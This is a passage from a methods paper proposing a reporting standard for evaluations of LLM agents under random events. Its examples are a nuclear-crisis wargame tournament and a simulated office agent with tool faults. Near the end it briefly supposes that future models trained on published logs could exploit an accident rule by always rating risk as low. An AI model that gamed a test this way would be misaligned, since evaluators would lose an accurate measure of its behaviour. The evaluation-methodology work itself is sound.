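4. Run one control arm without chance mechanics and one with two-sided noise. A recount by chosen action still includes attacks that accidents provoked, and only games without accidents leave those out. In the two-sided arm, accidents lower an action as often as they raise it. Orders are still unreliable, but there is little or no average push upwards. If agents escalate just as much in this arm as under the ordinary rule, the upward push probably isn't the main cause. This arm is only a diagnostic.

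   > Bold reached war in 0 of 400 games without accidents and in 11 of 400 games with two-sided accidents.

5. Compare the actual number of accidents with the number the rule predicts, for each agent and each side. A large gap means that an agent had unusual luck or that the code doesn't match the description. If the accident rate depends on something the agent does, such as rating the risk, researchers should add up the rates that applied on each turn.

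   > Bold had 43 accidents, and the rule predicts 40. Cautious also had 43, because both agents played on the same draws.

6. Report the luck share with an interval. It shows readers how misleading a single game could be. The write-up should name the agent and the outcome that it describes.

> Accidents explained 47% of the variance in whether Bold's games ended in war (95% interval 41% to 54%). We estimated this from 200 extra games in which we forced an accident.

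7. Compare agents on the same draws. Sharing draws usually makes the difference between two agents more precise, provided the program ties each draw to an event, as Buffalo and colleagues recommend. The write-up should explain which events count as the same.

   > On the same draws, Bold ended 0.50 rungs higher than Cautious on average (95% interval 0.45 to 0.55).

8. Report the ex ante risk of the agent's choices. An agent that gambles and gets away with it will have a clean record of outcomes but not a clean record of risks. Researchers should use the same accident rate for every agent, whatever its own risk ratings.

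   > Bold's choices carried an average risk of war of 5% per game. Cautious's choices carried none.

9. Replay every extreme outcome that followed a chance event. Researchers should decide before the runs which outcomes count as extreme, then test each one twice, once without the chance event and once with a milder choice. Arithmetic is enough when the game ends on that turn. Otherwise the agents have to play on from there many times.

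> All 21 of Bold's wars followed an accident. Each of these games would have ended on rung 3 if the accident had not happened, or if Bold had chosen rung 2 and the accident had still happened.

10. Measure umpire noise and incidental state. If a model acts as umpire, researchers should report how often its rulings change when it judges the same moves again, and how often a different model disagrees with it. They should also vary details that ought not to matter, such as the order of the menu.

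> The game has no umpire. Reversing the order of the rungs in the prompt changed the share of games in which Bold chose rung 3 from 50% to 52%.

11. Use verbs that match the evidence. "Chose" is for the chosen action only. "Reached" is for the executed action, whatever caused it. "Was pushed to" is for an action that a chance event changed, and the sentence should also give the rung the agent had chosen. Otherwise an agent that was one rung from war will sound as blameless as one that was three rungs away. "Willing to" also needs a chosen action as evidence.

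    > Bold reached war 21 times. Each time it chose rung 3 and was pushed to rung 4.

12. Release the logs, prompts, code, exact model versions and settings. Researchers should also commit to their seeds before the first run, because someone who can pick a seed afterwards can pick a lucky one. If a researcher ran the 21-game study of Bold five times with different seeds, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the five contained no war. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* suggests a remedy for a similar problem with the order of tools. The evaluator publishes a hash of the secret key before the runs and reveals the key with the results. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the key.

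    > All 800 logs are public, with the code and prompts. We published a hash of the seed list before the first run.

### The minimum and full sets

Every study with chance mechanics should include the seven items that need no extra play. The other five need extra play and are worth including when a study ranks models or might influence a decision to use one. The table lists the estimated extra play for a tournament the size of Payne's, which had 21 games and 658 decisions.

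| Item | Set | Extra play |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules of chance | Minimum | None |
| 2. Separate log fields | Minimum | None |
| 3. Both headline rates | Minimum | None |
| 4. Two control arms | Full | 42 games |
| 5. Actual and predicted accidents | Minimum | None |
| 6. Luck share | Full | 64 games |
| 7. Shared draws | Full | None, if planned from the start |
| 8. Ex ante risk | Minimum | None |
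| 9. Replays of extreme outcomes | Full | Up to 60 partial games |
| 10. Umpire noise and incidental state | Full | About 600 single decisions |
| 11. Accurate verbs | Minimum | None |
| 12. Logs, code and seeds | Minimum | None |

The control arms repeat the tournament twice. Estimating the luck share takes eight schedules with eight runs on each, as in Sakib's design, but for only one pair of models in one scenario. The estimate would be precise enough to show that luck matters, but not how much. If it were 35%, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 73%, assuming roughly normally distributed outcomes.

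The figure for replays assumes two extreme outcomes, as in GPT-5.2's case, with 30 continuations of each. To test incidental state, a researcher could save ten positions and sample each 30 times under each of two menu orders. This would measure the average effect of menu order to within about 8 percentage points and take 600 decisions, equivalent to about 19 games. A study with a model as umpire would also need repeat rulings, which take little compute because the game doesn't have to continue from them.

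The full set adds about 125 games plus the replays, or roughly six times the work of the original tournament. A researcher who can do only part of this should start with the 21 games without accidents. They double the number of games, but no analysis of the existing logs can replace them.

### The form for Payne's tournament

Payne published more than many researchers do, including the exact version names of all three models and the accident rates. The form below lists what Payne disclosed and what is missing.

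| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules of chance | Applies from 125 upwards. Probability of 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the model's risk rating. Adds one to three rungs. Only the affected side learns that it was an accident. | The odds of each jump size, and whether the models knew the rule in advance |
| 2. Separate log fields | 90 fields per turn, including choices and accidents | The random numbers do not appear in the list of categories |
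| 3. Both headline rates | Executed rates for four thresholds, and the chosen actions behind both of GPT-5.2's wars | Chosen rates for each threshold |
| 4. Two control arms | None | Both arms |
| 5. Actual and predicted accidents | 46 accidents, 34 for State A and 12 for State B | A count for each model, and the number predicted |
| 6. Luck share | None | An estimate with an interval |
| 7. Shared draws | None | Games in which the models face the same opponent, scenario, side and draws |
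| 8. Ex ante risk | The accident rates needed for a partial calculation | The risk each model took |
| 9. Replays of extreme outcomes | Both accidental wars identified | Replays of either |
| 10. Umpire noise and incidental state | A program with published rules resolves each turn, so there is no model umpire | Any test of menu order or similar details |
| 11. Accurate verbs | Correct in the main discussion, a caption and an appendix | Four footnotes say that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war |
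| 12. Logs, code and seeds | Code and full results online | A commitment to the seeds before the runs |

Payne could report most of the minimum set from the existing logs. They should show how many chosen actions reached each threshold and how the 46 accidents divide by model, and they should allow the total number of accidents to be compared with the number expected from the risk ratings. The code should contain the odds of each jump size, which are needed to finish calculating same-turn risk. Only the random numbers, if nobody saved them, and the commitment to the seeds could not be supplied now.

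Under the standard, the result for all-out war would read:

> GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in 2 of 14 entries but never chose it. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and was pushed to 1000 both times. Gemini reached all-out war in 1 of 14 entries and chose it that time. Claude neither chose nor reached it.

The report would also replace the statement that 95% of games had tactical nuclear use. It would give the number of games in which at least one side reached 450 or above, which is 20 of 21, and then the number in which at least one side chose to go that high. It would reserve the word "use" for games with an actual strike.

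### The same form for an office agent

The standard also fits tests unrelated to war. The agent in Sakib's simulated back office has 13 tools. In Sakib's training setting, each eligible tool call has a 25% chance of a fault, and about three quarters of runs include at least one fault.

| Fault | What happens | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Transient failure | The call returns an error, but a retry may work | 45% |
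| Rate limit | Every call fails until the agent has waited | 15% |
| Outage | The same request fails for the rest of the run | 10% |
| Stale read | The agent may see a record as it was before the latest change | 15% |
| Truncation | A list arrives incomplete, and the agent has to request the rest | 15% |

This table covers most of item 1. The shares change for tools that can't have every type of fault, such as a refund tool, which can't return a stale read. The rest of item 1 is what the agent learns about each fault. An outage returns an error, but a stale read may look like a normal answer.

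For item 2, the chosen action is the tool call and the executed action is what the system did with it. An office test also needs a field for what the tool told the agent. Sakib's test includes a fault in which the system makes a change but reports a timeout. Suppose an agent requests a refund, the system pays it, and the agent sees a timeout and requests the refund again. If the system pays twice, a log without the false report would make it look as if the agent had refunded the customer twice on purpose. With the report in the log, a reader can instead judge whether the agent should have checked the order before trying again.

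Ex ante risk also applies here, and it depends on how the agent handles errors. If only the first three types of fault apply to refunds, a refund request has about a 16% chance of a transient failure, a 5% chance of hitting a rate limit and a 4% chance of an outage.

| What the agent does after an error | Risk that the customer gets no refund |
|---|---|
| Gives up | 25% |
| Retries once, immediately | 13% |
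| Keeps retrying, and waits when it hits a rate limit | 4.5% |

These figures assume that each new attempt has the same odds unless an outage or rate limit is still in force, and that the agent doesn't run out of calls. If an outage blocks the refund on the first attempt, all three agents fail the task, and they would look equally bad in a table of outcomes. But the third agent did everything it could, while the first would also have failed after an error that a retry might have fixed.

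Sakib's design already includes some of the other items. It has an arm without faults, evaluates different agents on the same draws, and reports luck shares. In the experiment where the grader sometimes marks correct work as a failure, the simulator also records the true result, so both rates can be reported. In a two-sided version, the grader would also pass some failed work. Two-sided tool faults make less sense, because a broken tool rarely helps, so the form should allow "not applicable" with a reason.

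Incidental details may matter more in office tests than the faults do. In a study of 14 models with more than 500 benchmark runs, researchers at Princeton University found that agents often coped well with failures such as timeouts but could still fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A tester who reported the fault rule in detail but used only one wording could miss the larger problem. For item 11, a report should not say that the agent abandoned the refund when an outage blocked it.

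### Cost

Researchers with small budgets may not be able to afford the full standard, but the minimum set requires only better records and more careful tables. Adding the log fields before a study begins takes a few lines of code, and missing draws may be impossible to reconstruct later.

The full set costs more, but is probably still affordable. Payne's tournament produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, or 37,000 per game. Another 125 games would produce about 4.6 million words, or roughly 6 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the output would cost about $90. Prompts, replays and hidden reasoning could multiply that several times, but the total would probably still be less than the cost of the researcher's time.

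Shared random draws can reduce the number of repeat runs needed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), a study of disease models, reports dramatic reductions for some applications. The reductions will usually be smaller with language models, because their own sampling still varies.

The cost of repeated runs is a stronger objection for games with human players or tasks that take an agent days. A researcher who can't repeat those should complete the minimum set and write "not measured" for the rest, because reporting no luck share is more useful than reporting one estimated from three games.

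### Loss of realism

The standard leaves the main games unchanged, so they can still include accidents whose odds the agents don't know, as in real crises. The control arms are additional, and item 1 requires researchers to give the odds to readers, not to agents. An agent can play knowing nothing about the accident rule, as long as the researchers report this.

Publishing the rule creates a problem for later studies, because future models may train on the paper and its logs and could then exploit a rule like Payne's by always rating the risk as low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping test questions or answers private to reduce this contamination. That recommendation conflicts with releasing everything under item 12. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and logs of a finished study in full, then use new scenarios and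 accident rates in the next one. Researchers who need to reuse a scenario could give outside reviewers private access to it.

The arm with two-sided noise is unrealistic, so researchers should report its results separately and never average them with those of the main games.

### Users who care only about outcomes

A government considering an AI adviser might care as much about wars caused by accident as about wars the adviser chose, which is a good reason to keep executed rates in the headline, as item 3 does. But the government would face the accident rate of its own forces, not the one a researcher set in the simulation.

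If the report includes Bold's choices, the government can recalculate the risk for a different accident rate. Bold picks rung 3 half the time, so it would reach war in 0.5% of games if the accident rate were 1%, and in 15% if it were 30%. The government could not calculate this from a report that gave only the original game's 5% war rate. The recalculation assumes that Bold would make the same choices under the new odds. If the agent knows the odds, a researcher should test that assumption.

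The objection is stronger when the chance events in a test closely match those in real use. If a company measured how often its own tools fail and built those rates into the test, the executed success rate would be the best single estimate of what its customers would experience, and it should come first in the report. The company would still need to see the chosen actions to decide what to fix. Replacing the agent could help if it gives up after one error, but not if the refund system is down.
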